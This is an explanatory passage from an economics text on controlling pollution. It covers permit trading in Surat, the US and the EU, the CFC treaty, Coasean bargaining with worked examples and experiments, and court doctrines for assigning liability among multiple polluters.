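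Greenstone and colleagues separately estimated the gain from trading, using the 8,433 bids that plants made for permits. A plant that won't pay more than 9 rupees for a permit can presumably cut its emissions by another kilogram for about 9 rupees. The researchers used such bids to work out two plants' costs. If each plant had to stay within 1,090 kilograms, cutting one more kilogram would cost about 6 rupees at one and 14 at the other. If they could trade, the permit price would settle at 11.25 rupees. The plant with lower costs would cut its emissions to 366 kilograms, and the other would increase its emissions to 1,814. The trade would leave them 2,533 and 1,279 rupees better off, respectively.

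Across the whole market, abatement cost 11 percent less with trading than it would have under the old rules at the same total emissions. This figure covers only variable costs, such as running the filters and replacing their parts. It also depends on a model of how plants bid, so it is less certain than the fall in emissions.

The monitors cost more than the trading saved. A monitor costs about $5,000 per plant a year, while a market that cut emissions by 30 percent would save a plant only $648 a year on abatement. The case for the market is that people in Surat would live longer. Extending it to all 906 plants in the city that burn solid fuel would cost about $3.9 million a year, and by the lowest of four estimates, the longer lives would be worth more than 25 times that. The board has since brought the comparison plants into the market, which is still running, according to a summary of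 the trial by Greenstone and colleagues.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Most later permit markets were modelled on an American market for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. Part of the problem came from local air standards meant to protect people living near the stations. To meet them in the 1970s, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, which carried the gas tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

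*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the market Congress created in 1990 to cut yearly sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 about 3,200 units, with a limit of 8.95 million tons. The government gave the permits away, and owners could save unused ones for later years. Continuous monitors and a fine of $2,000 for each ton without a permit kept compliance near 100 percent.

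Between 1990 and 2004, power stations' emissions fell by 36 percent, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25 percent. Estimates of the permit market's savings compared with more rigid rules range from 15 to 90 percent, depending on which rules the researchers used for comparison. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts in emissions to cheaper rail freight and the rest to the market. Congress had freed the railways to set their own freight rates, and between 1979 and 1993 the cost of moving low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. But a rule that ordered every plant to install equipment for removing sulphur might have given owners no reason to buy the cleaner coal.

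More than 95 percent of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which Congress had not expected. Lakes and forests recovered slowly. Schmalensee and Stavins give estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year for the benefits and $0.5 billion to $2 billion for the costs.

Benefits on that scale justified a much lower limit, but the law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) change it. In 2005 the EPA instead required power stations in many eastern states to hand in extra permits for each ton, which in effect cut the limit there by two thirds. The price of a permit passed $1,200 that year, compared with $273 at the 2004 auction. Several states and electricity companies sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its emissions from spoiling the air in other states, and the plaintiffs argued that a power station couldn't meet that duty by buying permits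 from somewhere else. On 11 July 2008 a federal court agreed, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The rules that replaced the scheme allowed little trading between states, and at the 2012 auction permits sold for 56 cents.

The court case exposed a weakness in permit trading. Every ton counts the same, but a ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm upwind of a big city than upwind of farmland. Trading did not create pockets of very dirty air, but a system that charged more for tons that did more harm would have done better. Surat avoided the problem because its plants are only about 11 kilometres apart on average. The problem doesn't arise with carbon dioxide, because a ton does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

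### Europe's carbon market

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 for power stations and heavy industry, and later added some aviation and shipping. At first, governments handed out permits based largely on companies' own forecasts, so companies had an incentive to forecast high. The first count of actual emissions, published in 2006, showed that there were more permits than emissions. The price fell by more than half within weeks, and by the end of 2007 a permit was worth almost nothing. The recession that followed created another surplus, which by 2013 had reached about a year's worth of emissions.

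Since 2019 a reserve has taken permits out of the auctions when too many are in circulation. The EU has removed more than 3 billion permits since it began cancelling some of the reserve in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The permit price was about €80 a tonne in November 2025, according to Brannvoll's *EU ETS II postponed one year* (2025).

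Even the early market had some effect on firms. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) compared plants in the market with similar plants outside it, and estimated that it cut emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 without reducing firms' profits or jobs. A study of French manufacturers by Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found cuts of 14 to 16 percent. Both studies could make such comparisons because small plants were exempt, but the method works less well for the largest emitters, which have few similar plants outside the market. Emissions in the sectors the market covers have halved over twenty years. Journal du Net's *L'Union européenne assouplit son marché du carbone* credits the market for this, but subsidies for wind and solar power and a weak economy also contributed.

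Industrial emissions in the market fell by another 3.3 percent in 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*. But high energy prices have strengthened the position of governments that want cheaper permits, such as those of Italy and Poland. In July 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to loosen the system. The limit is due to shrink by 4.4 percent of a fixed baseline a year from 2028. The proposal would slow this to 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, according to *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (van Thuyne, 2026). Companies that commit to investing in cleaner production could get free permits until 2038 instead of 2034, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*.

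The governments and the European Parliament still have to agree to that proposal. In October they provisionally agreed on a smaller change that would let the reserve hold 700 million permits instead of 400 million before the EU cancels the excess (Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The extra permits could return to the market in later years if supply runs short.

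A steelmaker that gets free permits still has a reason to pollute less, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use. But the EU bases a plant's free permits on how much it produces and on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product. Like Sweden's refund on nitrogen oxides, this encourages cleaner steel but not less steel. The EU does this to keep production from moving abroad, which can raise total emissions, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*

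### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The most successful limit on a pollutant is probably the one on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, about two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They later agreed to stop production almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every country in the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and world production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 percent. The UN's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

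The treaty limited each country's total, and countries could transfer some of their allowance to one another. The United States divided its allowance among the companies that made or imported the chemicals, as permits they could trade. Only five American companies made CFCs, so regulators could measure production at the factories and did not have to track leaks from individual refrigerators.

DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits on them until 1986, when it came out in favour of an international limit. Substitutes were within reach, but they cost more, and a company that switched alone would have lost customers to rivals still selling CFCs. If all producers faced the limit, CFCs would become scarce and expensive, and buyers would pay for the substitutes.

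The treaty's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, after a few years, sell any to them. A country outside the treaty therefore lost suppliers and customers, and a factory had little to gain by moving there. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat made joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. A fund set up in 1990 also paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying.

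The treaty still depended on measuring the gases. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan allowed scientists to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China's government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Carbon dioxide is much harder to limit in this way because almost every country burns fuel, and no single substitute can replace all of that fuel.

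### When a limit makes polluters richer

DuPont's change of mind fits the Cournot market described earlier, in which five firms that cannot clean up earn 278 each. If the government gives each firm 12 free permits, output falls to 60, as it did under the tax of 28. The price rises from 16.7 to 40 above cost, so buyers lose as much as they did under the tax. But the firms pay nothing for their permits, and each earns 480.

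If the limit were 50 units, each firm would earn 500, the same as in a perfect cartel. In a real cartel, every member is tempted to cheat by selling more. Here the government fines firms that cheat, and the firms never have to agree on anything.

The firms get richer only because the permits are free. If the government auctioned the 60 permits, they would sell for 28 each, and each firm would be left with 144, the same as under the best tax. If it gave away about 40 percent of them and auctioned the rest, each firm would earn roughly what it did before the limit. Firms still gain from free permits when they can clean up, but they gain less. A firm that gets 12 free permits and can remove the harm for 15 a unit makes about 14 units, cleans 2 of them and earns 381.

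European electricity companies profited in this way in the market's early years. They got most of their permits free but raised their prices as though they had bought them, because each permit they used was one they could no longer sell. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits. In the American sulphur market, regulators set electricity prices according to costs, and Congress expected the value of the free permits to go to customers. When the limits made CFCs scarce, Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the makers' extra profit.

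Anand and Giraud-Carrier (2020), in *Pollution Regulation of Competitive Markets*, studied this effect in a model of rival firms that can cut output, clean up, trade permits or pay a pollution tax. They proved that well-chosen regulation can reduce pollution while raising the firms' profits above unregulated levels. They call the mechanism tacit collusion, because the rules give each firm a credible way to hold back output as its rivals do. Their technical appendix rules out the explanation that firms raise prices by more than their costs go up, since a rise in production costs always lowers profits in that model.

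Anand and Giraud-Carrier found a wide range of conditions, plausible in their view, under which buyers can gain too, unlike in the five-firm example. They still advise regulators to consider the effect on consumers first, since producers may well gain.

Firms can also collude to evade a limit. *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* studies the European car market from 2007 to 2018, when three German carmakers worked together to weaken the equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. They agreed, among other things, to fit small tanks for the fluid it uses. Breaking the rules together lowered the penalties each could expect. Carmakers and buyers gained, but the extra pollution left society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion worse off.

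## Coasean bargaining between polluters and the people they harm

Taxes and permits need a government that can measure pollution and fine those who cheat. Private bargaining needs only a law that settles who has which right, and courts that enforce contracts. Polluters and the people they harm can then negotiate the rest themselves. Coase never formally stated his claim about costless bargaining, which the economist George Stigler named the Coase theorem in 1966. In the usual modern version, costless bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, and the outcome is the same whichever side starts with the right.

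### A rancher and a farmer

In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray into a neighbour's field and eat the crop. One steer destroys crops worth 1 a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. Coase did not specify what the cattle earn, so suppose the rancher makes 5 from the first steer, 4 from the second, 2 from the third and nothing from a fourth. The third steer would add 2 in earnings and 3 in crop damage, so the best herd is two steers, which earn 9 and destroy 3.

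If the farmer has a right to his crop, the rancher must pay for what her cattle eat. A third steer would cost her 3 and earn her 2, so she keeps two. If the rancher has a right to let her cattle roam, she would otherwise keep three, but the farmer would pay up to 3 to be rid of the third, and she would give it up for anything above 2. Suppose they agree on 2.5.

| | Farmer holds the right | Rancher holds the right |
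|---|---|---|
| Herd | 2 | 2 |
| Payment | Rancher pays 3 | Farmer pays 2.5 |
| Rancher's income | 6 | 11.5 |
| Farmer's loss | 0 | 5.5 |
| Rancher's income minus farmer's loss | 6 | 6 |

The herd is the same size in both columns because a third steer would cost the rancher more than it earns her, either in compensation she would owe the farmer or in money the farmer would otherwise pay her. The right is still worth 5.5 to each of them, so they might fight over it in court.

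The rancher and the farmer can also agree to leave land unplanted instead of reducing the herd. Suppose the farmer spends 10 to grow a crop worth 12 on one strip of land, and the cattle destroy 3 of it. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the farmer still makes 2 and keeps planting, even though the surviving crop is worth only 9, less than it cost to grow. The rancher would pay up to 3 to have the strip left empty, and the farmer would accept anything above 2. A rule that only ordered the rancher to pay for trampled crops would not lead to this solution.

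### What a bargain needs

Bargaining has to start from a legal right, and Coase added that the parties must be able to predict what a court would decide. Suppose a mill dumps waste that it could treat for 10, and a single household suffers the whole 30 of harm. If the law clearly allowed dumping, the household would pay the mill 20 to stop. If the law clearly forbade it, the mill would have to treat its waste without being paid. But if the law is unclear and each side is 90 percent sure of winning in court, the mill won't settle for less than 18, which is 90 percent of 20, and the household won't offer more than 2, which is 10 percent. They go to court, although both would be better off agreeing on a payment and saving the lawyers' fees.

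Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*, reviewed prominent American court cases and found that many disputes that looked easy to settle went to trial anyway. They attributed this largely to disagreement over whether the polluter had the right to do the harm, and to doubt about whether the courts would enforce a right once someone had it.

Each party also needs to know what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose the household thinks treatment is equally likely to cost the mill 10 or 25. If it offers 25, the mill always accepts and the household gains 5. If it offers 10, the mill accepts half the time and the household gains 20 when it does, or 10 on average. The household therefore offers 10. If the true cost is 25, the mill refuses and does 30 of harm to save 25.

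Once they have a deal, the household has to be able to check that the mill is treating its waste, and to sue if the mill takes the money and dumps at night. There also have to be few parties. Oil companies that pump from the same underground pool harm one another as the lake mills do, because each hurries to pump before its neighbours and less oil comes up in total. All of them would gain from a joint plan. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found in 1984 that four or five companies could negotiate one, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and more than twelve could not agree on anything. They also found, as Deryugina and colleagues note, that companies had more trouble reaching private contracts when some knew more than others.

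The theorem also assumes that holding a right doesn't change how much people value it. A poor household might refuse 1,000 to give up clean air but be unable to pay 100 for it. The air would then be clean if the household held the right and dirty if the mill did.

Bargaining with competing firms is also difficult because paying them not to pollute attracts new firms. If the river mills have a right to dump and the households pay each of them 15 to treat its waste, each mill makes 5 more than it would by dumping. An owner who could not have covered her costs before may now open an eleventh mill and ask for 15 as well. Coase considered a milder version, in which the rancher keeps extra cattle only to make the farmer pay more. He thought such manoeuvres came before an agreement and did not affect the long-run result. That is reasonable for two neighbours who sign one contract, but the households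 would have to sign a new one with every mill that opened.

Coase's remarks on smoke and regulation suggest that he did not expect these conditions to hold for pollution that affects many people. In his 1991 Nobel lecture he said the theorem's conclusion should lead economists to "study the world of positive transaction costs". Economists still disagree about how useful the theorem is in practice. Of the textbooks that Deryugina and colleagues compared, six treated it as a curiosity, eight as useful in limited circumstances, and three as the basis for a workable policy.

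### Two factories and a laundry

In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which the Coase theorem fails even though bargaining costs nothing and everyone has full information. Smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C. On its own, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000. Any two of them can earn more by working together, and all three together can earn $40,000 by closing both factories.

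| Firms that cooperate | Combined profit if each acts alone | Profit together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| A and C | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| B and C | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| All three | 35 | 40 | 5 |

Suppose the factories have a right to make smoke, so the laundry has to pay them to close. A division of the 40 that the three firms have between them will last only if no firm or pair of firms could earn more by leaving. Economists call the set of such divisions the core. Here A and B must get at least 15 between them, A and C at least 31, and B and C at least 36. These minimums add up to 82 and count each firm twice, so the three would need at least 41. The core is therefore empty, which means that whatever deal the three make, some pair can do better by leaving it.

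Aivazian and Callen followed one such deal, in which A gets 4.75, B gets 9.75 and C gets 25.5. B and C together get 35.25 but could earn 36 as a pair, so they leave and take, for example, 10 and 26. A is left with 3. A and B now get 13 together but could earn 15 as a pair, so B leaves C for A. C falls back to 24 and can offer A or B a better deal, and the cycle continues without end.

If the laundry has a right to clean air, this doesn't happen. It can make both factories stop and earn 40 by itself. The factories could offer it at most 15, their joint profit, for permission to run, but their smoke would cost it 16, so it refuses. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) confirms that no group of firms can improve on this result. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the right, even though bargaining is free, which contradicts the theorem.

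Having more than one polluter isn't enough to empty the core. If A and B gained nothing by dealing with each other, the pairs' gains would be 0, 4 and 4, and the three firms would need a joint gain of only 4 to stay together. They have 5, so a lasting deal exists. The core is empty only when the two factories gain more than 2 by dealing with each other. Polluters who can profit from such a deal have an alternative to any offer their victim makes. Rival firms often do, since they can usually earn more by merging or fixing prices. The river mills' waste gives them no such reason to deal with one another, so something other than an empty core prevents a bargain there.

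Coase's reply, also called *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, came out the same year. He accepted the arithmetic but disagreed with the conclusion. He worked through six rounds of the endless switching, with each new pair splitting its gain equally, and found that the firms' average earnings settled at about 4.33 for A, 9.33 for B and 25.33 for C. Each would earn more under the three-way deal, which paid 4.75, 9.75 and 25.5, and the firms would know it. He also thought it odd to assume that firms could leave contracts at will. The three could remove any gain from leaving by agreeing that a factory that reopened would pay the laundry 10 a year, and that the laundry would pay 20 to the other factory if it made a separate deal with one.

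The penalties would hold the deal together once all three firms had signed it, but two of them could still sign a contract first and leave the third out. This doesn't matter much if the pair's contract is binding. B and C together then have 36 and A has 3, so only two sides remain, and those two sides can gain another 1 between them by bringing A in. Peter Bernholz showed in 1997 that binding contracts break the cycle. Guzzini and Palestrini get a similar result without binding contracts by assuming that firms that keep breaking agreements find it harder to make new ones. They add that this makes the three-way deal stable but doesn't guarantee that the firms ever reach it.

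Coase's last point was that a world without transaction costs is interesting only as a step towards studying the real one, and he compared studying that costless world closely to reading "the entrails of a goose". Guzzini and Palestrini take him to be suggesting that the problem would shrink once bargaining had a cost. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that it could also grow. If every contract costs 2, however many firms sign, each pair gains 2 and all three firms together gain 3, which is just enough for a stable deal. But if a two-firm contract costs 1 and a three-firm contract costs 2, each pair gains 3 and all three together also gain only 3, when they would need 4.5. They are then short by 1.5, compared with 1 when contracts cost nothing. Bargaining costs increase the shortfall whenever a three-firm contract costs more than one and a half times as much as a two-firm contract. That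 seems likely, because three pairs of firms must come to terms instead of one.

In 2009 Aivazian, Callen and Susan McCracken reported a laboratory test in which groups bargained over money. Groups with an empty core reached inefficient agreements and switched partners more often than groups with a stable division available, especially when it was unclear who held the right. Real disputes seldom have figures as clear as those in the laundry example, so nobody knows how often an empty core prevents a deal between polluters and victims.

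### Victims who leave it to others

Having many victims causes a simpler problem. The economists Dixit and Olson (1997) pointed out in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that people are free not to take part in voluntary bargaining. In their model, people first decide separately whether to join, and then only those who joined bargain.

In the river example, stopping one mill costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of the ten households, so at least four of them must share the cost to come out ahead. Suppose the households that come to a meeting bargain at no cost, split the bill equally, and pay the mill 10 if that leaves them better off.

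If exactly four households come, each pays 2.5 and gains 0.5. None regrets coming, because the deal would have failed with three. Each of the other six gains 3 without paying and would gain only 1 as a fifth member, so none regrets staying home. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the river is clean. But a meeting to which nobody comes is also a Nash equilibrium, since one household can achieve nothing alone. And if attending costs each household 0.6, the four each lose 0.1 by coming, and the equilibrium with clean water disappears. That cost is small next to the 20 that the households would gain together from the deal. In Dixit and Olson's model, too, outcomes ranged from very inefficient to fully efficient, and even tiny transaction costs ruled out the efficient one.

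The households also have to agree on which four should go. If they can't, and each goes with the same probability, the only nonzero probability that makes going and staying home equally attractive is about 13 percent. At least four households then go about 3 percent of the time.

The households could try a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign. Each household would then be indispensable, and would pay 1 and gain 3. But once four or more have signed, they would do better to go ahead without the rest, and the rest know it. Dixit and Olson ended by outlining a kind of coercion that restores the efficient outcome. For example, a town council could tax all ten households and pay the mill, but the households would then be relying on a government again. Lower transaction costs, which some people hope to get from AI agents that bargain for their owners, would not help, because bargaining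 at the meeting already has none.

Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. Every reasonable equilibrium is efficient with two players, but with more than two and voluntary participation, in some situations all of them are inefficient, because people gain by staying out of contracts that others will sign. According to Deryugina and colleagues, the same model shows that bargaining among many people still improves on no bargaining, even if it falls short of the best result.

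Laboratory players were more public-spirited than the theory assumes. When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game, groups fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in the larger groups. The loss may be larger among strangers who live downwind of the same factory.

### Laboratory bargains

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published the first explicit test of the Coase theorem in 1982. They put people in groups of two or three and gave each group a list of options that paid its members different amounts. A coin toss made one or two members controllers, who could pick an option without the others' consent, much as a mill with a right to dump can ignore its neighbours. The others could try to persuade the controllers to choose differently, and could offer them a share of their own earnings.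 About nine groups in ten chose the option with the largest total payoff, as the theorem implies.

The pairs divided the money surprisingly evenly. In one version, a controller could take 12 dollars without asking anyone, and the pair could earn 14 together. A controller who cared only about money would never accept less than 12, but controllers commonly agreed to split the 14 equally, taking 7 each. So the pairs reached the efficient outcome partly through a sense of fairness, which the theorem doesn't rely on. In a later experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer had people win the controller's role in a game and told them they had earned it, and controllers then kept more for themselves. A company that has run a factory for forty years may also feel that it has earned its position, and so expect a larger share.

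Hoffman and Spitzer also tested groups of up to twenty, which still mostly reached the efficient outcome. But the participants were already in the room, so nobody had to find the other members or wonder whether they would come. A bad deal also cost only a few dollars.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested a different assumption in 1990, that people put the same value on a thing whether or not they own it. They gave coffee mugs to 22 of 44 students and let them trade with the other 22. Because they chose the owners at random, about 11 mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds of trading. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 and the typical buyer offered less than $3. The same students traded tokens redeemable for a fixed sum of money about as often as expected, so they understood how the market worked.

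If people feel the same way about quiet or clean air, many bargains will fail even between two neighbours, and whoever gets the right first will tend to keep it. The outcome would then depend on who gets the right, even with no transaction costs, contrary to the theorem's prediction.

### Neighbours after a lawsuit

Lawsuits between neighbours come close to Coase's conditions. Once a judge has ruled, both sides know who holds the right, the parties are usually few, and they have already met. A loser who values the right more than the winner does should offer to buy it. In a 1999 article, the law professor Ward Farnsworth looked for such offers in twenty American cases about nuisances such as noise, smells and blocked light. In each case a court had granted or refused an order to stop the nuisance, and he interviewed the lawyers.

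None of the neighbours had bargained after the judgment. That could be because the courts had always given the right to the side that valued it more, so Farnsworth also asked the lawyers whether the neighbours would have bargained if the other side had won. The lawyers didn't expect so. Their two main reasons were that the neighbours had come to hate each other and that they did not think of the right as something to sell for cash.

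Twenty cases is a small sample, and neighbours who litigate to judgment are not typical. Most quarrels end earlier, some in private deals that nobody records. Farnsworth's cases are still awkward for the theorem, because hatred and refusal to sell are not transaction costs of the kind Coase listed, and a better-drafted law would not remove them. Courts can avoid the need for a sale by ordering the losing defendant to pay for the harm instead of ordering them to stop it.

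### Payments that did happen

Deals over pollution are hard to count because they don't need official approval. Most of the substantial examples that Deryugina and colleagues found had more than two parties. The researchers could tell that these deals left the signatories better off, since they had chosen to sign, but not whether a better deal was possible.

The best-known successful bargain was made in north-eastern France. In the 1980s the company that bottles Vittel mineral water noticed that nitrate was slowly rising in its springs. It came from the land above, where farmers had ploughed up pasture to grow maize and were using more fertiliser. The farmers were within their rights, and under French law the company could not treat the water and still sell it as natural mineral water. It could move, buy the land or pay the farmers to change. Danièle Perrot-Maître described the bargain in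 a 2006 study for the International Institute for Environment and Development.

The company first spent several years with French agricultural researchers working out how the farms would have to change. Farmers would give up maize, keep fewer cattle per hectare, compost their manure and use no pesticides. In return, the company offered contracts of 18 or 30 years, about 200 euros per hectare a year during the first five years, up to 150,000 euros per farm for buildings and equipment, and free labour to spread the compost. It also bought land and lent it to farmers who signed. The first seven years cost it about 24 million euros. By 2004 all 26 farms had joined.

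Vittel avoided the free-riding problem because one company received nearly all the benefit, so it would have paid the farmers even if its neighbours had contributed nothing. The company was also rich, and its product depended on those particular springs. Even so, it took more than ten years to reach agreement with 26 farms, and a village that drew its drinking water from the same ground could hardly have afforded the payments.

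American Electric Power ran a large coal-fired power station next to Cheshire, a village of about 220 people on the Ohio River. In 2001, new equipment meant to reduce the station's nitrogen oxide emissions increased the sulphuric acid in its smoke, and on some days a blue haze settled over the houses. The residents hired lawyers, and in 2002 the company agreed to buy the village for about 20 million dollars, with owners getting roughly three times the assessed value of their homes. In exchange, they promised never to sue over damage to their property or health. Most of them left, and the power station kept running.

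This resembles Coase's strip of land beside the cattle, where it was cheaper for the victim to leave than for the polluter to stop. The deal worked because the villagers were few, lived in one place, and could credibly threaten to sue. But it left out people outside the village who breathed the same smoke. Fine particles from a large power station travel for hundreds of miles, so nothing changed for most of the people the smoke harmed. The villagers' signatures show only that they preferred the money to staying under the haze and fighting in court, not that they were fairly paid.

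Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab burn the straw left from the rice harvest so that they can sow wheat quickly, and the smoke drifts across northern India every autumn. Burning is illegal, but the authorities seldom enforce the ban, so in practice farmers hold the right to burn. In a randomised trial, Kelsey Jack, Seema Jayachandran, Namrata Kala and Rohini Pande offered farmers in a random selection of 171 villages payments for not burning their fields. Some farmers were to get all the money after an inspector had checked the fields. Others got part of it in advance, with no conditions, and the rest after the check.

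Satellite images showed no detectable difference in burning between farmers offered full payment at the end and those with no offer, so the money went mainly to people who would not have burned anyway. Farmers who got part of the money in advance were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to keep to the contract, although they had less to gain by complying, and they burned significantly less than farmers with no offer. Clearing the straw in time means hiring machines, and many farmers either lacked the cash or doubted that the payment would come. Still, most farmers who were partly paid in advance did not keep to the contract.

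Jack and colleagues calculated that the payments that included money in advance were a cheap way of saving lives, because the smoke kills so many people. A research project made these payments, rather than the millions who breathe the smoke, and a government would have to use taxes to extend the scheme to the whole state. Such tax-funded payments would be a subsidy of the kind Pigou proposed, and they would solve the free-riding problem as Dixit and Olson suggested, by making everyone contribute.

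## Legal liability when many firms separately cause one harm

When a harm is untaxed and the parties can't bargain, its victims can still sue. The prospect of paying damages can deter a single polluter as effectively as a Pigouvian tax.

With ten mills, each can argue that its own share made no difference. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. Suppose the river smells only if at least five mills dump waste, and all ten do. The river would still have smelled if any one of them had treated its waste, so no mill is liable under this test and the households get nothing. If every batch adds to the harm, as in the original example, a household can pass the test, but it would have to bring ten lawsuits worth 3 each and prove in each one which part of the damage that mill caused.

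American courts have found several ways round this answer since 1904. None of them required proof that the firms had agreed on anything.

### The tanneries on Cayadutta Creek

John Warren owned a house with a meat market on a canal fed by Cayadutta Creek in New York State. He sued 26 mill owners upstream for polluting the creek over six years, and asked for $1,000 and an order for them to stop. He conceded that the damage from any one mill was nominal. The owners replied that he had no claim against any of them and couldn't combine the claims in one suit.

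The trial judge in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, Kellogg (1904), let the claim for a court order go ahead. He reasoned that each owner knew the others were draining into the same creek and that the combined smell was spoiling Warren's property. Suing the owners one by one for nominal sums would have ruined Warren, and a single suit was cheaper for the owners too. Kellogg assumed that each owner believed he had a right to use the stream, but he added that a court could "infer a unity of action" if it had no other way to reach them.

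New York's highest court agreed two years later, in a case that now listed forty defendants, most of them in the leather trade. Bartlett (1906), in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, borrowed an example from an English judge. One wheelbarrow left on a path may bother nobody, but a hundred can block it, and no owner can defend himself by saying that his own wheelbarrow does no harm. Bartlett also found a contrary case from 1878, in which California's supreme court ruled against a landowner whose fields were covered by waste from several mines, because the miners had not acted together. The same court, with almost entirely new judges, took the opposite view in 1880.

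A court that orders the mills to stop polluting doesn't have to work out how much harm each one caused, but the order binds even mills whose treatment costs more than the harm it prevents. Those mills could offer to pay their neighbours for permission to continue, though neighbours seldom make such deals after a judgment.

The rulings also did little to help Warren recover his $1,000. Kellogg held that each mill owed only for its own part of the damage, which Warren had already called nominal, and Bartlett left the question of damages open.

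### Salt water in a lake

C. H. Landers had drained and cleaned a small lake in Texas and stocked it with fish. By his account, two pipelines belonging to different companies broke around 1 April 1949. One spilled at least 10,000 barrels of salt water, the other spilled oil and salt water, and the fish died. Texas courts then held companies that had acted independently liable only for their own share of the damage. Landers could not show how much of the damage each company had caused, so under that rule he could not win against either one, whether he sued them together or separately.

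The Texas Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co* (1952). The judges thought the old rule rested on the belief that it was better for an injured person to recover nothing than for any wrongdoer to pay more than its share. They held the companies jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim of an indivisible loss can collect all of it from any one of the wrongdoers. A company that he sues can bring the others into the case. The court limited the new rule to losses that could not be divided among the wrongdoers, so one company alone would be liable for the trees and grass its salt water had killed on the way to the lake.

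The ruling only let Landers go to trial on his version of events, and the sum at stake was small, with the fish valued at $126.15. It mattered because few courts had gone that far. The judges found that nearly all American courts outside Oklahoma and Kansas still refused to impose joint liability when independent polluters spoiled someone's air or water.

In a later air pollution case, thirty-seven people living near LaSalle, Ontario, sued three companies with seven plants across the river in Michigan. They did not claim that the companies had conspired. Each plaintiff asked for between $11,000 and $35,000, and a federal court could hear a claim only if it exceeded $10,000. If each company owed only a third of an $11,000 loss, the claim against it would be too small.

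In *Michie v. Great Lakes Steel Division*, Edwards (1974) allowed a suit over several companies' mingled smoke to proceed. He expected Michigan's courts to treat the smoke as they already treated car crashes involving several drivers. He cited an older case to show why those courts had changed their rule on crashes. A car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a streetcar, and his widow got nothing because she couldn't prove which of the two had killed him. Under the newer rule, the wrongdoers must prove how much of the harm each caused. If they can't, each owes the whole loss, though the victim may collect it only once, and a company that pays can recover part of it from the others.

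### When only one of the firms did it

Every mill on Warren's creek contributed to the smell. Liability was harder to assign among the makers of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer or precancerous growths many years later. Each daughter's injury came from one company's pills, but by then nobody could tell which, because about 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock.

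Judith Sindell sued several makers of the drug DES. California's supreme court had faced a similar problem in 1948, in a case where two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third man and one shot had hit his eye. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove he hadn't caused the injury. Both possible culprits were in court in that case, but only five of about 200 makers were in court in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980).

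Sindell also argued that the makers had acted in concert, because they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. Mosk rejected this argument, calling the conduct parallel or imitative and common in any industry. He warned that treating it as joint action would make nearly every manufacturer liable for its rivals' defective products. He also refused to hold the whole industry liable for following a shared safety standard, partly because the government had largely set that standard.

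The court made each company pay according to its share of the market. The victim has to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each then pays its market share of her damages unless it can prove that it didn't make the pills that harmed her. Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer a loss of 1, and one company sold 40 percent of the drug. It probably injured about 400 of them. If all 1,000 sue, it pays 0.4 in each case, or 400 in total.

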